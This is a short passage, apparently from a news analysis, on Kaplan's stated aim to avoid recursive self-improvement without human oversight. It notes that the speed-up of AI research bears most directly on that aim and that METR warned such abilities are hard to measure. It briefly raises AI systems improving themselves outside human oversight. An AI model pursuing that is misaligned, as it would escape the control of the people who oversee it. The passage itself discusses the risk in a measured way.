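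Kaplan says he aims to avoid recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) without human oversight. Of everything in the exchange, the speed-up of AI research bears most directly on that aim, but loss gives only indirect evidence of it. The speed-up is also difficult to measure. Four days before its analysis of OpenAI's losses, METR warned in the title of an update, which Techkoll lists among its sources, that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.
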